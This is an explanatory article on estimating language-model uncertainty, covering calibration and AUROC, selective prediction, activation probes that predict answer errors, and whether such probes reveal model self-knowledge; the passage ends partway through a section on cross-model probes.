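# Reading a Language Model's Uncertainty from Its Activations or from Ensemble Disagreement

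## Uncertainty in language models and how its measures are scored

Uncertainty quantification for language models is the study of how to estimate the chance that a particular answer from a model is wrong. A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots built on such models give wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Readers therefore need some other sign of when to doubt an answer. So does a hospital that wants to send doubtful cases to a doctor, or software that acts on a model's output before anyone has read it. Some researchers look for that sign in a single model, either by reading the numbers it computes while producing an answer or by asking it for its confidence. Others put the same question to several models, or to several plausible versions of one model, and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

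### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability falls on "Paris". The software running the model then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats this with the longer text until the answer is complete. It can pick the most likely token each time or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling.

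The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its chosen tokens. This is the basic form of output confidence, the probability that the model assigns to the answer it gives. Longer answers get smaller products because they have more factors, so researchers often correct for length. Multiple-choice tests rarely need this correction, since the probability of a single letter is enough.

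Because a language model's answers are sampled, it can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, drew 100 answers to each question and compared the share that were right with the correctness of a single answer. Among trivia questions that a small open model got wrong in its single answer, its success rate over many answers ranged from 0 to 1. Whether one answer is right and how often the model answers the question correctly are therefore separate targets, and a score built for one can look poor when measured against the other.

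The model passes the text through a stack of layers to compute the next-token distribution. Each layer computes a vector for each token position, which may hold thousands of numbers. These vectors are the model's activations, or hidden states. A model with 32 layers that reads a 20-token question produces 640 of these vectors. The vector at the last layer and last position determines the next-token distribution, while the rest are intermediate results that users never see. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations while keeping the model fixed. They must choose which layer and position to read.

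### Uncertainty about the next word and about the facts

The next-token distribution describes what text is likely to follow, which is only loosely connected with what is true. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, studied biographies written by language models and found three kinds of uncertainty mixed together in this distribution. A model may divide its probability between claims it could make next, such as a person's year of graduation and their field of study. It may also divide its probability between wordings of the same claim, such as "art" and "painting", or between different facts, such as "painting", "acting" and "sculpture". Only the third kind bears on whether the biography is accurate.

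Token entropy, a common score, does not distinguish uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about the answer. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads. It is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when every option is equally likely. Token entropy averages this over all the positions in an answer. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that a choice between equally good phrasings therefore raises it just as much as a choice between rival answers. Token entropy can also be low when the finished claim is false. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which each token is very likely given the ones before it.

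One way to avoid the wording problem is to compare the meanings of answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question and had another language model reduce each to a short canonical form, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They used the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. This handles differences in phrasing, but a model that gives the same false answer every time still gets a high confidence score.

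### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

Uncertainty about the answer itself has two sources. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even for an ideal predictor because the input does not determine the answer. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) uses the example of asking which type of rock is most common in Earth's crust. Mafic rocks dominate the oceanic crust and granite dominates the continental crust, so a well-informed model could reasonably divide its probability between them.

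Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has failed to learn, and more data or a larger model could reduce it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) cites questions about rare facts as examples, such as which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. That question has one right answer, so a model that spreads its probability over several stations has not learned it.

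The distinction predates chatbots. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) wrote an introduction to it, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, in which they said the field had long treated uncertainty as almost the same thing as probability. The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds of uncertainty have different remedies. A web search may settle the question about the television station, but for the question about the rock, it would help more to ask the user which crust they mean. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) use the term more strictly, setting aside questions that a clarification could resolve. They focus on questions that stay open however the user words them, such as which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, which has several plausible answers.

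A single output distribution cannot separate the two sources of uncertainty. Suppose a model gives 50% to each of two answers. If both answers are correct and equally common, the model has nothing left to learn about the question, but if only one is right, the model is guessing. Tomov and colleagues proved that any distribution a model produces exactly matches one possible true distribution and is far from another. They also built two sets of ambiguous questions, estimating the true distribution of answers from how often the relevant facts occur together in text. On these questions, the performance of existing uncertainty scores as measures of the model's ignorance fell to nearly chance level.

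Staliūnaitė and colleagues asked a more practical question, whether such scores still predict errors, and found a milder problem. All six scores predicted errors less well on ambiguous questions, and adding an estimate of ambiguity improved the predictions. This is a reason for some caution about the field's benchmarks, most of which assume one right answer per question. Even in TriviaQA, a trivia collection that researchers commonly treat as unambiguous, about 16% of the questions are ambiguous. In a set drawn from natural queries, over half were.

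*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) defines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for running text in terms of prediction loss, the penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, which cannot foresee every word, is aleatoric, and any loss above that is epistemic. *Position* (2025), a critique of the usual vocabulary as applied to language-model agents, questions such a neat division and lists definitions of epistemic uncertainty that contradict each other. For example, if the evidence has ruled out all but two hypotheses, and those two make opposite predictions, epistemic uncertainty is at its greatest under a definition based on disagreement but nearly gone under one that counts the remaining hypotheses. Most of the ensemble research uses disagreement.

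### Calibration and discrimination

To compare uncertainty scores, researchers need a way of marking them, and they mostly ask two things: whether the numbers are accurate as probabilities, and whether they separate right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy as probabilities is calibration. Scores are calibrated if, among all the answers with a score of p, a fraction p are right, so that seven in ten of the answers with a score of 0.7 are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

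ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets that win, with ties counting as half. A coin flip would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

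A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for finding errors. Suppose a model gives ten answers, seven right and three wrong, and each gets a score of 0.7. Average confidence equals the share of right answers, so the ECE is 0. But the scores are tied in all 21 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5.

A sorted score instead gives 0.99 to each right answer and 0.90 to each wrong one. The right answer scores higher in all 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 1. But the scores are poor probabilities, since the answers given a 90% chance of being right are all wrong. If all ten answers fall into one bin, average confidence is 0.963 against a share right of 0.7, and the ECE is 0.263. If the two values fall into separate bins, the ECE is 0.277. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der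 Wense, 2026) criticizes ECE for this dependence on the choice of bins, among other things. It also describes the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The Brier score needs no bins and rewards both calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones, but it may not show which of the two is missing. Lower is better, so the flat score does better on this measure, with 0.21 against 0.243 for the sorted score.

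For most purposes the sorted score is still more useful than the flat one, because its fault is easy to repair. A set of labelled answers is enough to show that 0.99 should become 1 and 0.90 should become 0. No such adjustment can make the flat score separate right answers from wrong ones, because it gives every answer the same number. Yang and colleagues adjusted scores in this way using isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve from raw scores to observed success rates. On a set of hard factual questions, this cut the Brier score of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence from 0.467 to 0.027. However, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gets nearly all of these questions wrong, so a constant score close to zero would also have done well.

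Both faults occur in real models. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports models from several families whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but was badly calibrated, much like the sorted score. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe an extreme case of the opposite fault, a predictor that ignores its context and always gives each token its overall frequency in the language. This predictor is fully calibrated but uses none of the information in the context.

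Training also affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models, which have had only their initial training on text, were well calibrated at the level of meaning when they answered in a word or a sentence. They suggest this is because a model that put 70% on answers that were right only 60% of the time could lower its training loss by shifting some probability away from them, and training tends to find such simple improvements. Models were no longer well calibrated after instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, which turns a base model into an assistant, or when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Most people use models that have been tuned this way, often with written reasoning as well, but the makers of these models seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the technical reports for nine recent model families, including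 GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Answering only when the risk is low

The simplest use of an uncertainty score is to decide when a system should not answer. In selective prediction, the system answers only if a risk score is at or below a threshold, and otherwise abstains. The risk score can be as simple as one minus the confidence. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

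With the sorted score, the seven right answers have a risk of 0.01 and the three wrong ones a risk of 0.10. A threshold of 0.05 lets through only the right answers, for a coverage of 0.7 and a selective risk of 0. Raising the threshold to 0.10 lets everything through, which raises coverage to 1 and selective risk to 0.3. The flat score gives every answer a risk of 0.3, so the system answers either all ten questions or none. It could answer a random subset, but the expected selective risk would still be 0.3.

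The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold rises. For the sorted score, the curve stays at 0 until coverage reaches 0.7. If the system then admits the wrong answers one at a time, the curve climbs to 0.125 (one error in eight), 0.22 (two in nine) and finally 0.3. For the flat score, the curve is level at 0.3.

The curve can show differences between sets of risk scores that have the same AUROC. Suppose that, of the three wrong answers among the ten, one has the lowest risk score and the other two have the highest. The AUROC is 0.67, because 14 of the 21 bets win. The system always accepts the lowest-risk answer first, and that answer is wrong, so selective risk never falls below one in eight. Suppose instead that the order from safest to riskiest is four right, one wrong, one right, two wrong, two right. The AUROC is still 0.67, but the system can now answer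 four questions without an error. The second set of scores is therefore more useful to anyone who needs a very low error rate.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found that some of the models they tested gave wrong answers with almost no entropy, which made those answers look among the safest. When the 8-billion-parameter model Ministral answered biomedical questions, no threshold on an entropy score brought the error rate down to 15% unless the system abstained on nearly every question.

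Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on factual questions and found middling discrimination, with AUROC mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. At an AUROC of 0.71, reducing the error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers. At 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only once AUROC reached 0.95. The exact figures depend on how the simulation distributes the scores, but the general size of the loss is hard to dismiss. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how harmful an error is compared with an abstention.

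### The signals and what they require

Researchers use six kinds of signal to estimate a language model's uncertainty. Output confidence, verbalized confidence (what the model states when asked) and probes each use one model and one answer. Repeated samples show whether one model gives the same answer again. An ensemble is a set of separate models whose predictions researchers compare. Bayesian methods consider a range of plausible values for one model's weights, the numbers set in training, and measure how much the predictions vary across that range.

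Access to a model often determines which uncertainty measures someone can use, before accuracy becomes a consideration. Activations are available only to a model's developer and to users of open-weight models. Even token probabilities have become harder to get. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message returned when they are requested from reasoning models. According to Anthropic's documentation, its OpenAI-compatible interface ignores the setting that requests them. A user on Google's forum found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did not return them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*).

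The compute required varies just as widely. Yang and colleagues report that running a probe takes less compute than generating one token, whereas drawing ten repeated samples means generating ten full answers. Fadeeva and colleagues left ensembles out of their comparison because of the computation involved. The labels column below covers only the labels needed to produce each signal. Turning any of the signals into calibrated probabilities, or choosing a threshold for a target error rate, also requires some labelled answers.

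| Signal | Access | Labels | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | Token probabilities | None | Almost none |
| Verbalized confidence | Text only | None | A short extra reply, longer if the model reasons first |
| Probe | Activations | Answers marked right or wrong | Training once, then less than one token per question |
| Repeated samples | Text; some versions also use token probabilities | None | Several full answers, plus a comparison of their meanings |
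| Ensemble | Predictions from every member | None beyond the members' own training data | One run per member, plus training any members that do not yet exist |
| Bayesian weights | The weights, and usually training data | Ordinary training examples; no right-or-wrong marks | Fitting the range of weights once, then usually several runs per question |

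## Predicting errors from a model's activations

A correctness probe uses a model's activations to estimate the chance that the model's answer is right. Researchers have built such probes since at least 2022 and still follow much the same procedure. They mainly disagree about which activations to use, what the probe should predict, and how complicated it needs to be.

### Building a correctness probe

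Predicting a model's errors starts with a set of questions that have known answers. The model answers each one, and a grader marks the answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. These labels apply only to that model, because another model would fail on different questions. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) used about 1,000 questions from each of seven datasets, training on 80% of the answers and testing on the rest.

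Automatic graders can mislabel answers that a model gives in its own words. Srey and colleagues checked several graders against a person who marked 100 answers from each of three datasets. ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap with the reference answer, matched the person's grades on 85% of trivia answers but only 55% of science answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small language model used as a grader, matched them on 98% of trivia answers and 94% of science answers. A probe trained on word-overlap labels would partly learn to predict how the model phrases its answers.

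The next step is to choose a layer and a token position and record the activation there for every answer. Call this vector h. A linear probe turns it into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of the products of each number and its weight. The constant b shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. For example, 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12.

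Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −log(p) when the answer is right and −log(1 − p) when it is wrong. If the probe outputs p = 0.88, the loss is 0.13 for a right answer and 2.1 for a wrong one.

Activations in Qwen3-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so a probe on one activation vector has 4,097 adjustable values. With only 800 training answers, the probe could fit every label without learning anything that applies to other questions. Researchers counter this by penalizing large weights (regularization) or stopping training early. They also test the probe on questions they didn't use to train it or choose its layer.

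### Where in the text to read

A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the end of the question are the same whichever answer it then samples. A probe placed there can flag a likely error before the model writes anything, but it gives every possible answer the same score. A probe placed after the answer can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

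Early studies differed in the text they had the model read. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained an extra output head to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They measured P(True) separately, by showing the model a proposed answer and asking whether it was true. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on the activations of models reading ready-made true and false statements rather than their own answers.

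*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compared linear probes trained at many layers and token positions. The probes used activations from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which answered questions from ten datasets without restrictions on answer length. Middle and later layers generally worked best. The signal was strong just after the question, weakened as the answer went on, and peaked at the "exact answer tokens", which are the tokens that determine whether the answer is correct, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city".

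The table gives AUROC for two of the models from Orgad and colleagues. The bottom row uses only the lowest raw score that the model gave to any token of the exact answer, without a probe.

| What the detector reads | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, math | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at end of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at last token of answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
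| Probe at exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Output score at exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Reading the exact answer instead of the last token gives a gain of 0.02 to 0.18. Some of this gain is unrelated to probes. On the math questions, the output score for Llama rose from 0.75 over the whole response to 0.89 over the exact answer because it no longer included the surrounding words.

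Reading activations at the exact answer tokens requires locating those tokens first. Orgad and colleagues used a language model to do this, and *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that GPT-4o located them with about 97% accuracy. This method adds a call to another model for every answer, and it suits short-answer questions better than essay requests.

Orgad and colleagues also used their probe to choose between answers. They sampled 30 answers to each question, took the one with the highest probe score, and compared this method with several baselines, including choosing the model's most frequent answer. The probe made little difference where the model was usually right. But it raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the model did not favor the right answer, such as those where it usually gave one particular wrong answer and only occasionally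 the right one. They concluded that a model can encode which answer is right and still produce a wrong one. The result shows that the activations contain information that the frequency of answers does not, but it doesn't settle whether the model knows the answer.

Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to identify kinds of error. The probes could recognize questions on which the model gave many different answers, with AUROC between 0.84 and 0.90 across the four models. They were much worse at recognizing questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). Repeated sampling also misses these errors, which is why users most need a probe to catch them.

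### Predicting one answer or the success rate

A probe's labels can describe either a single answer or the model's success rate over many answers to the same question. Yang and colleagues call these the response target and the capability target.

They also proved how the two are related. For any score that depends only on the question,

capability Brier score = expected response Brier score − average variance of correctness

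Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and a probe predicts a 0.7 probability that its answer is correct. This prediction matches the success rate exactly, but if each answer is scored 1 when right and 0 when wrong, the expected squared error on a single answer is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A probe that uses only the question can't remove this error, because it comes from the random choice of answer, but a probe that uses the answer could.

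The right label therefore depends on the decision. The model's success rate on a question is useful for deciding whether to pass the question to a stronger model before either has answered, but deciding whether to show a finished answer requires a label for that specific answer. Yang and colleagues showed how much error comes from confusing the two by predicting whether a model would get at least one of k answers right, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^k if its success rate is p. On 500 math problems with 16 attempts each, a question-only probe trained on Qwen3-8B's success rates had a mean squared error of 0.027. Using the actual correctness of one sampled answer in place of p gave an error of 0.125, even though that label was perfectly accurate for that answer.

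Sampling 100 answers to every training question takes a lot of compute, and fewer may be enough. Yang and colleagues found that, on trivia, probes trained on 10 answers per question did about as well as probes trained on 100 for one model and slightly better for the other two.

Their question-only probes use the activation at the last token of the question, averaged over all layers. On TriviaQA, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the true success rate was 0.63 to 0.64 for all three models, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. On the much harder SimpleQA, the correlation was between 0.03 and 0.16. The Brier scores on SimpleQA still looked excellent, at 0.013 to 0.031, largely because the models answered only 2% to 4% of those questions correctly.

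Among signals that use only the question, the probe ranked questions best on all seven datasets for Olmo-3-7B, but gpt-oss-20b's own stated confidence did better than the probe on six of the seven.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, also used activations at the last token before the answer but combined the layers differently. They fitted a probe to the output of every attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier tokens, and kept the best probe in each layer. They then averaged the scores from these probes across all layers. The averaged score had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Fitting a separate weight for each layer added at most 0.0072 to AUROC, and with little training data it could make predictions worse, because it requires estimating how the layers' scores vary together.

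These results are good evidence for averaging over layers, but weaker evidence that activations can predict a model's errors before it makes them. Three of the four benchmarks put a statement in the prompt and asked whether it was true. Only TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, tested whether the probe could predict errors in answers the model had not yet written.

### Comparing designs under the same conditions

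Studies of probes often change the input, the labelling method and the prompt at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which change caused an improvement. Srey and colleagues varied these choices separately. They compared 19 kinds of input on seven datasets and five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, using the same linear probe for each. The inputs included raw activations, attention patterns, output probabilities and geometric summaries of how activations change from layer to layer.

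Simple inputs did best when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Activations averaged over all layers and generated tokens had an average AUROC of 0.83. The last token's activation at the last layer had 0.82, as did the lookback ratio, which measures how much attention the model pays to the prompt compared with its own earlier output. Entropy had only 0.58, but this may be unfairly low because Srey and colleagues averaged it over every generated token, and several of their prompts required fixed words such as "Answer:" that give no information about the answer.

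Replacing simpler probes with small neural networks improved the results for weak inputs but hardly changed them for raw activations. More labels helped, though most of the improvement came from the first 128 to 256. A hospital or law firm could grade that many answers by hand, but later questions would need to resemble the graded ones. Raw activations lost much of their lead on other kinds of questions.

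How well probes predicted errors depended on the prompt. Srey and colleagues asked models for the answer alone, for one sentence of reasoning and then the answer, or for step-by-step reasoning. Probes generally did worst with the single sentence, and longer reasoning recovered some of the loss. They suggest that one-sentence explanations add stereotyped text with little information about correctness. On one set of math problems, however, reasoning made Gemma 3 12B more accurate and its errors easier to detect. They switched off the models' built-in reasoning modes for all these tests, so the results may not apply to current models that reason at length before they answer.

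The probes had a high AUROC, but their outputs were not reliable as probabilities. The average ECE for the last token's activation was 0.22, so the stated chance of being right was typically off by about 22 percentage points. The question-only probes of Yang and colleagues had an ECE of about 0.03 on TriviaQA. Yang and colleagues had nearly 7,500 training questions, while Srey and colleagues had about 800 per dataset. This probably explains part of the difference, though Yang and colleagues were also predicting success rates instead of single answers. A probe's calibration is worth checking before its output is shown to users as a percentage.

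### A difference between two averages

A linear probe can work only if right and wrong answers differ along some direction in the space of activations. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) measures how much of the difference lies along the most obvious direction. It uses three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three datasets of ready-made responses, each labelled as factual or as a hallucination (plausible text that is false or unsupported).

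Lee and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of each response, averaged it separately over the factual and the hallucinated responses, and subtracted one average from the other to get a single direction, the mean shift. Scoring responses only by their position along this direction gave an average AUROC of 0.834. A linear classifier using all of the roughly 4,000 dimensions reached 0.928, or 0.952 with strong regularization. When they removed the mean-shift direction from the activations, AUROC fell to 0.499, which is chance.

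The fall to chance is not very informative, because it would happen with any data. Removing that direction makes the two class averages identical, which leaves logistic regression nothing to use, whatever other differences remain. The stronger evidence is that this one direction, out of thousands, predicts errors so well by itself, even though it accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the activations. A small neural network's AUROC was also within 0.002 of the regularized linear probe's, and none of twelve more elaborate designs beat the probe.

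A linear classifier can also capture most of what the single direction misses. The dimensions of an activation vary together, so a good classifier gives less weight to those that are noisy or redundant. Fisher's linear discriminant does this by multiplying the mean shift by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of dimensions varies together. That matrix is hard to estimate when there are thousands of dimensions. A version that pulls the estimate toward a simpler matrix reached 0.920, closing about 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952. The gains from elaborate probes may therefore have come more from handling noisy estimates than from detecting complex patterns.

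The results above are for responses that the models read but did not write. Lee and colleagues compared ready-made answers with the model's own answers in a small test of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA. A probe on the ready-made answers had an AUROC of 0.943. But when they used the mean shift from those answers to score the model's own, the AUROC was 0.477, no better than chance. The mean shifts for the two kinds of answer pointed in almost unrelated directions. An AUROC of 0.95 is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe will detect a model's own mistakes. The 0.82 or 0.83 that Srey and colleagues reported is a more realistic figure.

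The case for linear probes is also less settled when the task is to detect errors in individual tokens of free-form text. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that small neural networks outperformed linear probes at this task. Lee and colleagues attribute such results to the difference in setting.

### Finding errors in long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of facts, and a single score for the whole text doesn't show which ones to check. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score each token as the model writes. They focused on entities such as names, dates and citations, because these occupy specific tokens and a search can often confirm or refute them.

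The researchers had models write detailed answers on topics including biography, science and law. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities, searched the web for each one and labelled it as supported or not. Any entity without enough evidence counted as a hallucination. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. In texts with planted errors, the procedure found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the correct entities.

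The probe applies the same formula as before to each token, but a high score now means a likely error. A false entity can contain correct tokens. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the final digits are wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore first trained the probe on every token's label, then gradually shifted to a loss that counts only the highest-scoring token in each entity. This loss requires at least one high score in a false entity and low scores for all tokens in a true one.

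On long factual answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87. Token entropy and a version of semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning, both scored 0.71. On medical questions of a kind absent from the probe's training data, the probe scored 0.87 and token entropy scored 0.65. Some researchers train probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness.

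The advantage was smaller for short answers and sometimes disappeared. On trivia questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92. A likely reason is that a short answer involves few of the choices of wording and topic that inflate entropy in long text.

Training data for long answers is much more expensive than graded trivia, but Obeso and colleagues found no good substitute for it. On long answers, probes trained only on short ones scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC than probes trained on long ones, however many short examples they had. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on short ones.

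Adding LoRA adapters improved detection further, raising AUROC for the 70B model to 0.90. These adapters are small sets of added weights, trained together with the probe while the original weights stay fixed. Unlike a plain probe, they change what the model writes. For Llama 3.1 8B, a penalty on departures from the original model's output distribution kept this change very small. AUROC with the penalty was 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the linear probe.

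Even the best of these detectors would make many mistakes in use. The version with adapters caught 72% of the false entities in the 70B model's long answers, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. In a text with 90 correct entities and 10 false ones, it would flag about seven of the false ones and nine of the correct ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms. Some of these apparent mistakes may be labeling errors. Because the detectors check only entities, they can also miss a sentence that connects two real people in an untrue way but contains no false name or date.

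Obeso and colleagues also ran text written by one model through a second model that had its own trained detector. AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of what the detector achieved on its own model's text. An open model could therefore be used to monitor a closed one whose activations are unavailable, though this requires processing all the text a second time. But a detector that works almost as well on another model's writing may be picking up features of the text itself, and may depend little on the internal state of the model that wrote it.

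## Whether activation probes detect self-knowledge

A probe that predicts a model's errors suggests that the model knows when it is wrong. The argument is that a linear probe is too simple to work out the answers itself, so if it can separate right answers from wrong ones using only the activations, they must already contain the information it needs. Since the activations are part of the model, the model must have information about its own errors, even when it states a wrong answer without any sign of doubt.

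This conclusion needs more support, because many things can predict an error without amounting to knowledge of it. An insurer can predict which drivers are likely to crash from their age and mileage, without learning how well any of them judge their own driving. For a probe's success to count as evidence of self-knowledge, several other things should also be true:

- The probe predicts errors better than someone who has only read the question.
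- A model's own activations predict its errors better than another model's activations do.
- The signal depends on whether the answer is true, and not only on whether the model has recalled something.
- The signal carries over to situations that the probe's training data did not cover.
- The probe adds something to the model's output confidence.

All of these premises have some support, mostly on factual questions. The support is much weaker for math, and none of the premises holds for every kind of error.

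Philosophers call the special way people know their own minds "privileged access." *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice without observing their own behavior. For a language model, the corresponding test is whether an outsider with the same text could identify the model's state just as well. The paper describes an experiment in which a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. A different model did equally well when given the same prompt and sentence, so the correct answer was not evidence of introspection.

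*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed. In one study it covers, a model trained to predict its own behavior did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behavior. In another, models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Both studies tested what models say about themselves. Probes can instead test whether a model's activations contain private information about its errors.

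### Recognizing hard questions

The simplest alternative explanation to self-knowledge is that a probe recognizes hard questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested how much a probe could predict from a question's subject matter alone. They reduced each question to its names and nouns, put these into a sentence beginning "This text discusses", and trained probes on the model's activations for that sentence. These probes kept 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance on TriviaQA and 76% on MATH, which contains difficult math problems. On GSM1K, which contains grade-school word problems, they did no better than chance.

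Much of what a question-only probe detects is therefore the question's topic, or how familiar its names are to the model. An outside observer can also identify the topic, though familiarity may differ between models.

A stricter way to control for question difficulty is to compare two answers to the same question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this with a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token, where an ordinary model runs them once. The questions were synthetic logic puzzles that gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

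An earlier version of the experiment used all the text before the model's final answer line. In a sample that Kirin checked, 56% of these texts stated the correct conclusion, so the probe could have been responding to an answer already in the text. The new version used only the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and left out responses that had already stated an answer.

On the first set of puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. This gap is weaker evidence of hidden information about success than it first seemed, because puzzles that need longer proofs go wrong more often, and the token probabilities did not take this into account.

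Kirin then tested 1,164 new puzzles and added six facts about each to the baseline, including its length, the number of reasoning steps it required and which option was correct. The baseline's AUROC was now 0.681, almost the same as the activations' 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for this gain was −0.006 to 0.109, so it may have been zero. The baseline was demanding because it included the correct option, which nobody would know for a new question.

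The activations did better when Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle. In 73 such pairs from puzzles the probe was not trained on, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. Puzzle difficulty cannot explain this result, because it is the same for both answers in a pair.

However, the information was also visible in the text. A simple classifier based on word frequencies, given the same 48 tokens, chose the right answer in 75% of the pairs. Kirin later analyzed 237 pairs and found that in 78% of them, the model reached its conclusion sooner in the wrong answer than in the right one. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the others. This suggests that both methods may have detected signs in the opening words that the model would reach its conclusion early.

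On these puzzles, the probe used information that the question alone does not give, but someone reading the model's reasoning could have found much the same information. The result may also not extend to other tasks or models. The probe's accuracy was compatible with chance both on grade-school math problems, where it chose the right answer in 53% of 253 pairs, and on logic puzzles with a closely related version of the model, where it did so in 57% of 102 pairs.

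### Using another model's activations

Ashuach and colleagues asked whether a model's activations contain anything about its errors that another model's activations do not. They divide the information in an activation h into two parts:

h ≈ public information + private information

Public information is anything any model could extract from the question, such as its topic. Private information is specific to one model, such as whether it has retrieved a fact from memory.

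A probe that predicts a model's errors may use information private to that model, or information that other models also extract from the question. To distinguish these, one study had several models process the same questions. Suppose two probes are trained to predict whether Qwen will answer correctly, one from Qwen's activations at the end of the question and the other from Llama's activations for the same question. If the Llama probe does as well as the Qwen probe, the Qwen probe's accuracy can be explained without private information.

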